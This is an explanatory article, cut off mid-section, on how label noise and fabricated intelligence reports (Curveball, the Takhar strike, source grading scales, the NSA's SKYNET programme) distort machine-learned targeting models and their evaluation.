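# Training targeting models on unreliable or falsified intelligence labels

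## How a targeting model gets its labels, and how labels go wrong

A machine-learned targeting model is a program that sorts people, vehicles, buildings or signals into classes such as "militant" and "not a militant", or "military site" and "civilian site". Engineers give a learning algorithm a large set of examples, each labeled with an answer, and the algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The model can then score unlabeled cases. This method, called supervised learning, is also used to build spam filters and software that reads X-rays.

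A label is the answer attached to a training example. Ground truth is the actual state of the world that the label should record, and label noise is any difference between the two, whatever its cause. The person who opens an email knows whether it is spam, but a targeting model rarely has labels from anyone with such direct knowledge. Its labels come from intelligence reports, analysts' judgements and old databases, and they concern people who hide what they do and places the analysts cannot visit.

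Most of these systems are secret. The public knows about them from a few leaked or published documents, from unnamed people who talked to journalists, and from the operators, who sometimes deny what those people allege. It is usually hard to tell from these sources how a label was made. The courier in the following pages and the numbers attached to him are therefore invented.

### From a report to a score

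An informant tells a case officer that a man in a border town carries messages for an armed group, and hands over a phone number. Weeks later, an interception system records a call from that phone in which the speaker mentions "the delivery". A translator writes a summary. An analyst reads both items, finds them consistent, and writes in a report that the phone's owner is "probably a courier". She then fills in a database form, where the field for a person's role has a fixed list of options. She picks "courier", and the database entry doesn't include the "probably" from her report.

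Two years later a team of engineers wants a model that finds couriers from phone records. They export every number whose role field is "courier" and use these as positive examples. For negative examples they draw numbers at random from the other subscribers, whose roles nobody has checked (this is called positive-unlabelled learning). For each number they compute features such as how often the phone changes its SIM card, how far it travels and at what hours it goes silent. The algorithm looks for combinations of features that separate the two groups. The model scores millions of other phones, and somebody sets a threshold or takes the highest-scoring phones. An officer sees a phone number and its score, perhaps with a map, and decides whether to watch, arrest or strike.

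Labelling an image takes fewer steps. An annotator looks at a frame of drone video, draws a box around a vehicle and picks a class from a menu, so they judge what the vehicle is and record it within the same few seconds.

A label's provenance is the record of where it came from, who made it and when anyone last checked it. Unless someone designed the export to keep that record, the label reaches the training set without the informant, the translator's doubts or the date. A name backed by three independent sources then looks the same as a name supplied by a single informant who needed money.

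A wrong entry can do harm without any machine learning. If an officer looks up the number, reads "courier" and acts on it, the false record endangers the man it describes. Once the entry becomes a training example, it can also endanger people who never appeared in the database, because the model searches for others who resemble him. Correcting the record fixes the lookup at once, but a trained model keeps the old pattern until someone retrains it.

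### Five causes of a false label

Suppose that the man is not a courier. The simplest explanation is an honest mistake. The translator may have misheard, the analyst may have confused two men with the same name, or a clerk may have typed a wrong digit. Civilian security work has a milder version of the same problem. In *Enhancing Robustness of On-line Learning Models on Highly Noisy Data*, Zhao, Birke and colleagues (2021) study software that detects attacks on connected devices and failures in data centres. They note that operators of varying expertise annotate the failures, and they list subjectivity, data-entry mistakes and malicious injection among the sources of wrong labels.

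The label may also be wrong because the definition was loose. The man carries parcels for anyone who pays, and some of his customers belong to the group. The analyst may have had every fact right, but whether the man counts as a courier depends on a rule that nobody wrote down. If two analysts interpret the rule differently, their labels will conflict and somebody may notice, but comparing labels won't reveal the problem if the whole office shares the same broad interpretation.

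A third reason labels go wrong is that they get old. He did carry messages for one summer and then stopped. The entry was true when the analyst made it but is now false, which makes it a stale label.

An informant may also make up a story for gain, either because the case officer pays for each name or because the informant owes a debt to the man he names. If a second agency picks up the story and passes it back, it can look like independent confirmation. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting.

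Finally, the enemy may have planted the label by feeding a false story to an informant or making calls from an innocent person's phone. Deception resembles fabrication in the records, but it mislabels different cases, because a paid informant invents what his buyer wants to hear, while the enemy plants falsehoods that protect something it values.

All five causes of labeling error leave the same word in the same field, but they differ in which cases they affect. Which cases are mislabeled often matters more for a model than how many are.

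### When wrong labels do little harm

The theory starts from the mildest assumption, that every label has the same chance of being wrong. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, surveys what mathematicians have proved about this case and harsher ones. The founding result is from Dana Angluin and Philip Laird in 1988. Let a share η of the labels be wrong, at random. A rule whose true error is R will then disagree with the labels at a rate of

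η + (1 − 2η) × R.

As long as η is below one half, this rises with R, so the rule that fits the noisy labels best is, on average, also the rule that fits the truth best. Finding that rule takes more data when more labels are wrong. Angluin and Laird's bound on the number of examples grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², so it is about 2.8 times as high with 20% of the labels wrong as with none wrong, and 25 times as high with 40% wrong. The bound assumes that the correct rule is among those the algorithm can choose.

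Experiments support much of this. Zhao and colleagues trained several classifiers on 14,000 records with randomly altered labels and tested them on 6,000 clean ones. For attacks on connected devices, a neural network with 40% of its training labels altered did about as well as one trained on unaltered labels. Simpler methods lost accuracy faster.

Real labelling errors are seldom so even-handed. An agency that fears missing a courier will wrongly add more names than it wrongly leaves out. Class-conditional noise covers this: the error rate depends on the true class of the case and on nothing else. Let m be the share of true positives that carry a negative label, and r the share of true negatives that carry a positive one. Take people with a given set of features, of whom a share p really are couriers. A person in this group can receive the label "courier" by being one and getting the right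 label, with probability (1 − m) × p, or by not being one and getting the wrong label, with probability r × (1 − p). Adding the two gives

labelled probability = r + (1 − m − r) × true probability.

A model trained on enough of these labels will estimate the left-hand side of the formula. With m = 0.2 and r = 0.1, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.73 and a true probability of 0.5 becomes 0.45. People still rank in the same order, because the formula is a straight line that slopes upward whenever m + r is below 1. But an officer who asks for everybody the model scores above 0.5 will get only those whose true probability is above 0.57. People with no chance of being couriers will score 0.1.

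Anyone who knew m and r could undo the distortion, but they can't be determined from the labels alone. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows that even for class-conditional noise, many combinations of error rates and true distributions produce the same noisy data, so finding the rates requires further assumptions. An agency that only wants a ranked list could still tolerate this kind of noise.

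### When the errors follow a pattern

This reassurance depends on m and r being the same for everybody. Under instance-dependent noise, the error rate varies with the features of the example. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives the general formula, which is the same linear one except that m and r change from case to case. People are then no longer guaranteed to stay in the same order.

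Traders in the border town travel between two markets every week and swap SIM cards to save on charges. Analysts have learned to associate such habits with couriers, so they wrongly label 60% of the innocent traders they look at, compared with 2% of the innocent farm workers. They miss 20% of the real couriers in both groups. A trader with a 0.05 probability of being a courier therefore has a 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.61 probability of being labelled one. For a farm worker with a 0.5 probability of being a courier, the figure is 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.41. The trader ranks higher despite being ten times less likely to be a courier.

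The algorithm is working correctly. It has only features and labels to learn from, and weekly travel between the markets does predict the label, so the model learns the analysts' error as if it were part of what "courier" means. More data of the same kind will not help, because a larger sample averages out random errors, but this error is consistent and the model will learn it more reliably.

Menon and colleagues also show that label errors do not change the best yes-or-no decision at the 50% mark if, within each group of people with the same features, the error rate is below one half and is the same for real targets and non-targets. The rate can differ between groups. This result applies only to the 50% mark. An agency that wants to act above a true probability of 0.9 would need a cut-off of 0.82 on the predicted probability of being labelled a target for people whose labels are wrong 10%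 of the time, and 0.66 for people whose labels are wrong 30% of the time. To set these cut-offs, the agency would have to know which error rate applies to each person.

The ranking also survives if errors are more common on truly ambiguous cases than on clear ones (with a further condition on how the two error rates differ). To test this kind of noise, Menon and colleagues flipped some of the labels in a set of handwritten zeros and nines, most often for digits near the boundary between the classes. An ordinary linear model trained with about 27% of the labels flipped still sorted correctly labelled test digits with 90% accuracy, but with about 44% flipped, accuracy fell to 62%.

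Honest misjudgement of hard cases plausibly produces this pattern, but the other causes need not. Under a loose definition, a labeller can confidently mark someone as a "courier" who is nowhere near the boundary, such as a fighter's cousin who lends him a phone. A label also becomes stale when its subject changes after the last check, even if the change would be obvious to a visitor.

Poor evidence also makes some wrong labels more likely than others. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, built 90 test settings by degrading small photographs, handwritten digits and tabular records with blur, static, missing values and similar corruptions, then having a pool of classifiers label the results. In a low-contrast picture, a dog's fur and snout are hard to make out, so the dog could plausibly be labelled a cat but not a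 lorry. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on some of these settings in ways they did not under comparable amounts of noise from fallible labellers. The pictures are very different from surveillance video, but the finding is a reason to distrust any noise tolerance stated only as a percentage of wrong labels.

Even when 97% of the labels in a file are correct, the labels for traders can be worthless. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) therefore requires the two error rates to sum to less than 1 for every kind of case separately, so that the recorded label stays informative about the true one in each, "rather than merely agreeing with it on average". The file alone is not enough to work out how the error rates differ between kinds of case. *MIND* (2026), which proposes a method for this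 kind of noise, starts from the fact that error rates that vary with the features cannot be identified without additional constraints.

Adversarial noise occurs when somebody chooses the wrong labels on purpose. The harm depends on what the adversary controls, and the survey by Diochnos compares two classic theorems on this. In the first, by Robert Sloan, the adversary may change only labels, and only on examples picked by chance. The number of examples that suffices against random label flips also suffices here, at any noise rate below one half. This is because each time the adversary leaves a label correct, the correct rule has one fewer disagreement with the labels, while a bad rule's disagreements fall by at most one.

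Michael Kearns and Ming Li let the adversary replace the whole example, features included. Under those conditions, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε if the adversary controls a share of ε/(1 + ε) or more of the data. For a target of 5% error, that share is 4.8%. The proof uses a kind of case that makes up only a share ε of the world. The adversary shows that case with the wrong label as often as it appears with the right one, so the learner can't tell which label is correct. An enemy who parks dummy tanks for the drone to film comes closer to this situation than to Sloan's, because he supplies the picture as well as the mistake. But the theorem describes a worst case, and we can infer little from it about any particular decoy. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines data poisoning as the deliberate injection of crafted malicious samples into training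 data. In data poisoning, the attacker also picks which examples to alter.

### How many of the flagged people are targets

Suppose that the labels were perfect. Most of the people whom a model flags could still be innocent, because real targets are rare. Four quantities settle the matter. The base rate is the share of real targets in the population to which someone applies the model. The miss rate is the share of real targets that the model fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it flags. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real targets, follows from the other three:

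precision = (1 − miss rate) × base rate ÷ [(1 − miss rate) × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)].

The fraction is the number of targets found divided by the number of people flagged. Suppose a model is applied to a million people, and it misses 20% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (these numbers are also invented).

| Base rate | Targets flagged | Non-targets flagged | Precision |
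|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 400,000 | 5,000 | 98.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 44.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

The model is the same in every row. An engineer who tests it on equal numbers of couriers and non-couriers will get the precision in the first row, while an officer who runs it over a whole province may get the precision in the last. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate.

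The same arithmetic applies to the labels, since an analyst who sorts people into couriers and others is also a classifier, with miss rate m and false-alarm rate r. If m = 0.2, r = 0.1 and one in a hundred of the people she examines is a courier, about 90% of all her labels are right, but only 7.5% of her "courier" labels are. If half the people she examines are couriers, 89% of her "courier" labels are right. How carefully somebody selected the cases before she saw them can matter as much as her skill.

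### Testing on labels from the same source

Engineers normally test a model by training it on part of the labelled data and comparing its answers with the labels on the rest. When those labels may be faulty, the test measures how often the model's answers differ from the labels, which Diochnos calls the disagreement rate. Diochnos distinguishes this from risk, which is how often the answers differ from the truth.

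When label errors are purely random, the gap between a model's measured and true error is manageable. By Angluin and Laird's formula, if 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model will appear wrong 10% of the time and a model with a true error of 5% will appear wrong 14% of the time, so the better model still has the lower measured error.

Patterned errors have the opposite effect. Suppose a test file of 10,000 people contains 100 real couriers, 300 innocent traders and 9,600 others. The analysts have labelled all the couriers and traders "courier" and made no other mistakes, so 97% of the labels are correct. A model trained on labels from the same office flags exactly those 400 people. On the test it has no misses and 100% precision, but its true precision is 25%. A model that flagged only the 100 real couriers would appear to miss three quarters of its targets, and a team relying on the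 test would reject it.

Splitting the file differently or collecting more of the same data will not reveal the error, because the analysts' habit shaped both halves. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026), which covers labels that organisations produce in their ordinary work, notes that most research has tried to make models more robust to noisy labels, while less has examined whether the reported performance can be trusted.

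Researchers who study label noise usually start from data they trust. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), for example, only the training data contains wrong labels, and the test labels are clean. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes the resulting trade-off: experimenters either add artificial errors to clean data, which don't follow the patterns of real ones, or use data with real errors and measure accuracy against a faulty test set. The artificial errors also tend to be less harmful. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (2024), a review, found that studies rarely simulate errors that depend on the features, although it describes these as the most compelling simulation. Published figures on how much label noise a model can tolerate therefore tend to reflect the least harmful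 kinds of noise.

An agency with a file of suspected couriers has no version of it known to be correct. It can estimate the file's accuracy from how far separate sources agree, but this requires assumptions about how those sources err. Or it can draw an audit sample, a random selection of entries that somebody checks by independent means. Checking the entry for the man in the border town would mean finding out what he carried, and for whom, without asking the informant who named him or the analyst who accepted the claim.

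## Curveball and paid informants: fabricated reports that passed as intelligence

Intelligence services rarely let outsiders trace a label back to the person who supplied it, but a few official inquiries have done so for reports that turned out to be false. Although none of the cases below involves machine learning, the inquiries' findings give a fair idea of what engineers would find in a database built from human sources.

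### About a hundred reports from one man

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. His story was false, but it was the main basis for the US belief in such plants before the 2003 invasion. The Senate intelligence committee examined the case in 2004, and a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction reconstructed his file in detail in 2005.

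A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the Pentagon's intelligence agency that collects reports from human sources. Drogin and Goetz identified the foreign service in the Los Angeles Times as Germany's BND. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense HUMINT Service sent almost 100 of his reports to the other US agencies. The foreign service kept the Americans away from Curveball, saying he would refuse to speak to them. The Senate committee found that the Americans had no direct access to his debriefers either, according to The Vindicator's *Senate report*.

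Nobody on the American side checked who Curveball was. A Defense HUMINT official told the commission that the agency was only a "conduit" and that judging the source was the analysts' job. The CIA's weapons analysts found the reports detailed, technically plausible and consistent with earlier intelligence. This was a reasonable check of the story, but a well-informed engineer could pass it without having seen a mobile plant.

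The analysts' wording then became more certain each year. In December 2000 they wrote that credible reporting from a single source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 they judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the US agencies jointly expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The commission attributed this change largely to Curveball. The uncertainty was lost over two years and several documents, whereas the "probably" in the invented courier example disappeared when an analyst filled in a form.

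### How one source came to look like several

Three other people seemed to confirm the story, with one report each. An asylum seeker described transportable plants in June 2001 and retracted the claim in October 2003. A man connected with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, said Iraq had decided to build mobile laboratories. Within months, the CIA and a foreign intelligence service judged him a fabricator. Only the classified version of the commission's report describes the third source in full.

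Four people supplied roughly 103 reports, and about 97% of those came from Curveball. The 2002 estimate attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources", which gave officials the impression of much broader support. An engineer who exported these reports as training examples without the sources' identities would have about a hundred positive examples and the same impression of broad support.

Some of the other supposed confirmations led back to Curveball himself. In December 2002 an aide to the CIA's deputy director listed the reasons for believing him. One was that several intelligence services had judged his core reporting reliable, but at least one foreign service that backed him was relying on Curveball's own reports. Another was that American contractors had replicated his design and found that it worked. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the arms-control expert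 Milton Leitenberg later concluded that apparently nobody had produced anything beyond drawings.

In spring 2003 coalition forces found two trailers in Iraq. Curveball picked out components in photographs of the trailers that were like those he had described, and the CIA presented the trailers as probable mobile biological weapons plants. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the invasion, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

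These confirmations were circular reporting. They would also have distorted the results of any method that estimates a label's accuracy from agreement between sources, unless the method accounted for where each claim originated.

### Why the warnings did not remove the claims

Doubts about Curveball began in May 2000, when a Defense Department official on loan to the CIA met him for a medical check. The official noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. In early 2001 that service reported that he was "out of control" and it could not find him. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was still inclined to believe much of what he said.

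Satellite pictures also contradicted Curveball, showing a wall across the path that his trailers supposedly took. Analysts set this aside and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure the Iraqis had put up to deceive them. They had some reason to suspect deception, because Iraq had hidden weapons work before 1991. But an analyst who treats missing evidence as a sign of good concealment has no way to discover that a label is false.

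The most serious warning came at a lunch in autumn 2002. According to the CIA division chief who dealt with the service handling Curveball, its representative said that Curveball was crazy and might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny all this if asked officially. In December, one of the division chief's subordinates argued at a heated CIA meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst argued the opposite and prevailed.

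The division chief told the commission that he warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell used the mobile plants in a speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. McLaughlin remembered no such warning. The division chief also said he mentioned the problem to the CIA's director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech, but Tenet denied that they had discussed it. The commission found that many people at the CIA knew of the concerns, but found no evidence that the agency's leaders passed them to Powell. It also observed that the criticism became milder when written down and as it moved up the hierarchy. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* quotes an e-mail in which a CIA official wrote that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning".

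Five senior German officials gave Drogin and Goetz an account more favorable to their own service. They said they had warned the Americans, and that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. The statement about what Curveball claimed is hard to reconcile with the commission's account, in which he claimed to have been present in 1998 when an accident during a production run killed 12 workers.

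Investigators exposed Curveball's fabrications using evidence from other sources. His former supervisors in Iraq said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began there. Travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and formally recalled his reports that May. It suspected he had lied to get permanent asylum and found no sign that the Iraqi National Congress or anyone else had directed him.

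The man connected with the Iraqi National Congress is a more worrying case for anyone who builds a dataset, because his claim stayed in use even though he was caught quickly. In May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice, a formal warning that a source has made things up, but it didn't recall his report or attach the notice to it electronically. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise the report as his, which its text did not always make obvious. By July they were using the report again. It went into the October estimate and Powell's speech, even though a Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended the meetings to prepare the speech. The official later said he had not realised the material came from this source.

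Defense HUMINT then began to reissue fabricated reports with the notice attached. In 2005, the agencies still had no system for tracking which sources each finished assessment relied on, so nobody could easily find the assessments that needed correction. The service had also never recalled the report from the asylum seeker who changed his story.

A training set has the same weakness. An engineer who exported reports in June 2002, a month after the fabrication notice, would have received the fabricated report without a warning. Even a proper recall would not have changed the engineer's copy. To undo the damage, somebody would need to know which source each label came from and which models were trained on it.

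### Bounties, denunciations and the Takhar strike

In Afghanistan and Pakistan after 2001, people had a financial reason to name others. US leaflets promised large rewards for members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in his 2006 memoir that his country had handed 369 people to the United States and earned bounties worth millions of dollars. Also in 2006, Mark and Joshua Denbeaux of Seton Hall University studied the Defense Department's own summaries on 517 Guantanamo detainees. Where the summaries identified a captor, it was Pakistan or the Afghan Northern Alliance in 86% of cases and US forces in 5%. The label "enemy fighter" therefore often began with somebody who may have had a financial interest in it, although these figures do not show how many of the prisoners were innocent.

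Bad identifications continued long after the first captures. Human Rights Watch's *The US Must Address the National Guard Shooting Suspect's CIA Training* (2026) cites a researcher's finding that the Zero Units, Afghan strike forces that the CIA trained and oversaw, often targeted civilians because of mistaken identity or poor intelligence.

A US air strike in Takhar province on 2 September 2010 hit a convoy campaigning for a parliamentary election. *Reconstructie aanval in Takhar met burgerdoden van 2 September 2010* (2011), a set of Dutch notes on the later investigation, reports ten civilian deaths. The strike is an unusually well-documented case of disputed identity, but a poor example of denunciation, because the known evidence points to phone tracking and hardly any human informants.

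ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010) gives the account of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. ISAF officers and officials from two Afghan ministries reviewed the strike and concluded that it had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's deputy shadow governor of Takhar and a senior member of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan. They were "very confident" that he was in the car. They said that his companions had carried weapons, that the aircraft's video showed no campaign material on the outside of the car, and that the strike had hit only one of the six vehicles. They could not rule out civilian casualties.

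Clark (2011) interviewed survivors, witnesses, police, Afghan officials and senior officers of the special forces unit responsible, and concluded instead in *The Takhar attack* that the dead man was Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. The unit had been following Amin's phone calls. According to The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'*, its officers came to believe that Amin now had a phone he had once called, and that he was using "Zabet Amanullah" as an alias. But Zabet Amanullah was a real and prominent person, and Clark thought the analysts could have discovered this from election coverage on television.

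The special forces officers denied confusing two men. According to Clark's study, as reported in Emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011), they called the technical evidence irrefutable and said they had targeted the telephones and were not tracking a name. In May 2011, ISAF still maintained that Amin and Amanullah were the same person.

The strongest evidence against this is that Amin was alive. Michael Semple of Harvard interviewed him in Pakistan after the strike. Clark compared the biography the special forces had given her with Amin's own account and two other independent sources, according to a passage of her work reproduced in Foust's *Pretty Unreal* (2011). Amin had been the deputy shadow governor at the time. So the military seems to have correctly described a real insurgent but attached the description to another man's phone.

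This was an error in a record that people read and acted on. It would become a training error as soon as someone exported the phone's data as a positive example, and the model would then learn from the calls and journeys of a man on an election campaign. Checking the label against the military's own files would not catch the mistake, because ISAF had already reviewed the case and confirmed the label.

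### Grades for sources and for claims

Intelligence officers do have a standard way to record doubt about a report. British naval intelligence devised it during the Second World War, and NATO adopted it. A letter grades the source, mainly on past performance, and a number grades how likely the particular claim is to be true. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gives the version that the US Army used:

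| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

A claim that seems probably true and comes from a fairly reliable source is rated C2, with the letter rating the source and the number rating the claim. The Army's manual told officers to judge the two independently, since a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular claim is true.

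Officers did not do this in practice. Samet summarises an Army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace described in 1968, in which fewer than half of the reports were graded. Of the graded reports, 87% had a letter and a number from the same row of the table, and 74% were graded B2. Irwin and Mandel suggested in 2019 that officers are comfortable choosing B2 because it marks a report as useful without making them look overconfident. Baker and Mace also compared the grades that officers gave on an intelligence course with the answers the school considered correct. The officers differed from the school about one time in seven on the letter and about half the time on the number. A flow chart to guide their decisions did not help.

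Samet studied how officers interpret the letter and number grades. He tested 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course, in two sessions two weeks apart. In one task, he told them that a computer fault had removed one of the two grades and asked how likely each possible value of the missing grade was. Ten captains treated the grades as unrelated, as the manual required. The other 27 expected the letter and number to match, such as a 3 with a C.

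Samet also asked the captains for the probability that a report with a given grade was true. Their answers ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". They agreed much more on the order of the grades. When Samet ranked their answers for 25 combinations of letter and number, the average correlation between two captains was 0.89. They also gave more weight to the number, as a number one step worse reduced the estimated probability about as much as a letter two steps worse.

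Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), a team that included Mandel, showed 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 nonexperts combinations such as A5 and E1, without any report attached, and asked them to rate each on scales from 0 to 100. The analysts judged information graded E1 slightly more likely to be accurate than information graded A5. In two comparisons of less extreme mismatches, they gave the letter and the number about equal weight. When rating how trustworthy the information was, they gave more weight to the source. The nonexperts answered similarly, which suggests that training made little difference.

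It is still unclear whether mismatched grades make people less consistent. Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu reported in 2023 that people's repeated judgements matched their earlier ones less closely when the letter and number grades clashed. Kelly and colleagues used a different measure of error and found the smallest error for moderately mismatched grades. They found the same pattern when they reanalysed the 2023 data, and they consider the evidence inconclusive.

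All of this research is about how people assign and interpret grades. Neither Samet nor Kelly and colleagues compared the grades with what had happened, so an engineer can't use their results to estimate how often a B2 report is true.

### Weighting the training examples by grade

An engineer could still try to use the grades. A learning algorithm normally counts every example equally when it adds up the model's errors. The engineer can give each example a weight, so that disagreeing with a weak source costs the model less:

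total error = sum of (weight of the example × the model's error on it).

Suppose a file holds 1,000 "courier" labels. Sources graded B supplied 600, of which 10% are false, and sources graded D supplied 400, of which 60% are false. The engineer weights each label by the average probability that Samet's captains gave to its source's letter grade, 0.73 for B and 0.36 for D. Then another source graded B adds 100 labels he invented. All the numbers except the two weights are made up.

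| Treatment of the labels | False share before the fabricator | False share after | Fabricator's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 30% | 36% | 9% |
| Weights by grade | 22% | 31% | 11% |
| Only sources graded B | 10% | 23% | 14% |

The weights repair part of the damage from sources already known to be weak. Dropping the D sources repairs more, but it also throws away 160 real couriers. The last column shows that the more the engineer trusts the grades, the more influence a trusted fabricator gains, because his labels keep their weight while others lose theirs.

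Curveball would probably have scored well under such a scheme. The 2002 estimate called him "credible", apparently meaning only that his story was technically plausible. Three apparent confirmations would have supported a grade of 1 under the wording of the number scale. Samet had asked what a 1 means when a few sources confirm one another on something highly improbable.

Weighting also does little when the grades hardly vary. If three quarters of the labels carry a B2, as in the Army exercise, those labels all get the same weight, whether they are good or bad. Multiplying a weight for the letter by a weight for the number would in effect count one judgement twice, because most officers treat the two as nearly the same. The captains' separate averages for C and 3 multiply to about 0.35, but they gave a C3 report a probability of 0.60. An engineer who assigned steadily lower weights from A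 to F would also give a source graded F, often only because it is new, less weight than one known to be unreliable.

The negative examples in the border-town file are phones drawn at random, so they have no informant and no grade. If the sources in one province are poor, grading will reduce the weight of the couriers found there but leave the random phones at full weight. The model will then learn to rate people in that province as less likely to be couriers, even though the engineer knows only that the informants there are worse.

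A grade can also go out of date. Weights calculated from the original grades would not have reflected the fabrication notice of May 2002 or the asylum seeker's retraction. At Takhar, the officers considered their phone data irrefutable, and the interception may well have been accurate, but a high grade for the interception would not have established who was carrying the phone.

Limiting the total weight given to any one source would protect better against another Curveball. His hundred reports could then count as one, as long as the database recorded that they all came from him. The limit would still fail if an allied service passed on his story under a different source name.

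Samet proposed replacing the two grades with a single probability for each report and keeping a running record of how often each source proved right. Soldiers can update an informant's record the same day if he reports hidden weapons, because they can dig where he says, but if he names couriers, somebody first has to find out whether those people were couriers.

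## SKYNET: seven known couriers and 55 million phone users

In 2012 a team at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, took a few phones that it believed al-Qaeda couriers used and trained a model to find similar ones among about 55 million phones in Pakistan. The agency called the programme SKYNET. The engineers in the invented border-town example used the same method. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the team's slides (NSA's *SKYNET*, 2012), and the news site The Intercept published them in May 2015.

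A courier is valuable to an intelligence agency because he can lead it to the person whose messages he carries. According to The Intercept (2015), the CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking a courier through his calling patterns. The couriers in the slides serve al-Qaeda's senior leaders, so there may have been very few of them.

### Seven phones and eighty features

The team wanted to find "different people using phones in similar ways", without following calls from suspects they already knew. They used bulk call records from Pakistan's major telecom companies, according to a second NSA presentation, *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* (2015), published by The Intercept. They computed 80 features for each phone from such records. The slides list only a few, such as the number of different cell towers a phone connected to and its average daily incoming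 calls.

The second presentation lists behaviour that the NSA considered suspicious: rarely using a phone except for incoming calls, often changing the SIM card or handset, often switching the phone off, travelling overnight and visiting airports. It also gives a rough weekly route for a courier "as described by the targets", so part of the agency's picture of a courier came from the suspects' own words. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) also lists social media activity as a feature, but neither presentation mentions it.

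The positive examples were seven pairs of a phone number and a SIM card identity. The team wrote only that somebody had "provided" them, so their source is unknown. A chart divides them into "remote comms" and "local comms", which suggests that the couriers did different jobs. There may also have been fewer than seven couriers, since one who changed SIM cards could account for two pairs.

The first model averaged the features of the known couriers into one typical courier, called a centroid, and scored every other phone by its distance from that average. The second was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, each built from a random part of the examples and features. A decision tree sorts phones through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone made calls from more than 40 towers, and the algorithm picks the questions that best separate the courier phones from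 the rest. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

To test the random forest, the team left out each of the seven phones in turn, trained it on the other six and 100,000 random Pakistani phones, and checked how highly it scored the missing one. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a target.

### What the results table shows

The team reported five settings:

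| Positive examples | Method | Features | False-alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | Mean reciprocal rank | "Tasked" phones in top 500 | "Tasked" phones in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random guessing | None | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Known couriers | Centroid | All | 20% | 1/18,000 | not given | not given |
| Known couriers | Centroid | Outgoing | 43% | 1/27,000 | not given | not given |
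| Known couriers | Random forest | Outgoing | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Known couriers and "Anchory selectors" | Random forest | Outgoing | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

The false-alarm rate and the mean reciprocal rank come from the test with 100,000 random phones. For the false-alarm rate, the team set the threshold so that the model missed half of the couriers, then measured the share of random phones that scored above it. To get the mean reciprocal rank, they sorted the phones by score, divided 1 by each hidden courier's position in the list, and averaged the results. A perfect model would score 1. The last two columns come from a run over all 55 million phones. The Intercept interprets "tasked" phones as those the agency already had under surveillance.

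Random guessing flags half of the innocent phones to find half of the couriers. With all the features, the centroid flagged 20%. With only the "outgoing" features (presumably those based on outgoing calls), it was barely better than guessing, and its mean reciprocal rank was worse. A false-alarm rate depends heavily on which innocent people are in the test. Earlier experiments had gone better, but the centroid's results became "much worse" when the team compared the couriers with phones that were active in Pakistan and had never left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

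The random forest then cut the rate from 43% to 0.18% with the same seven couriers and the same kind of features. Adding labels cut it further, to 0.008%.

### Labels from a keyword search

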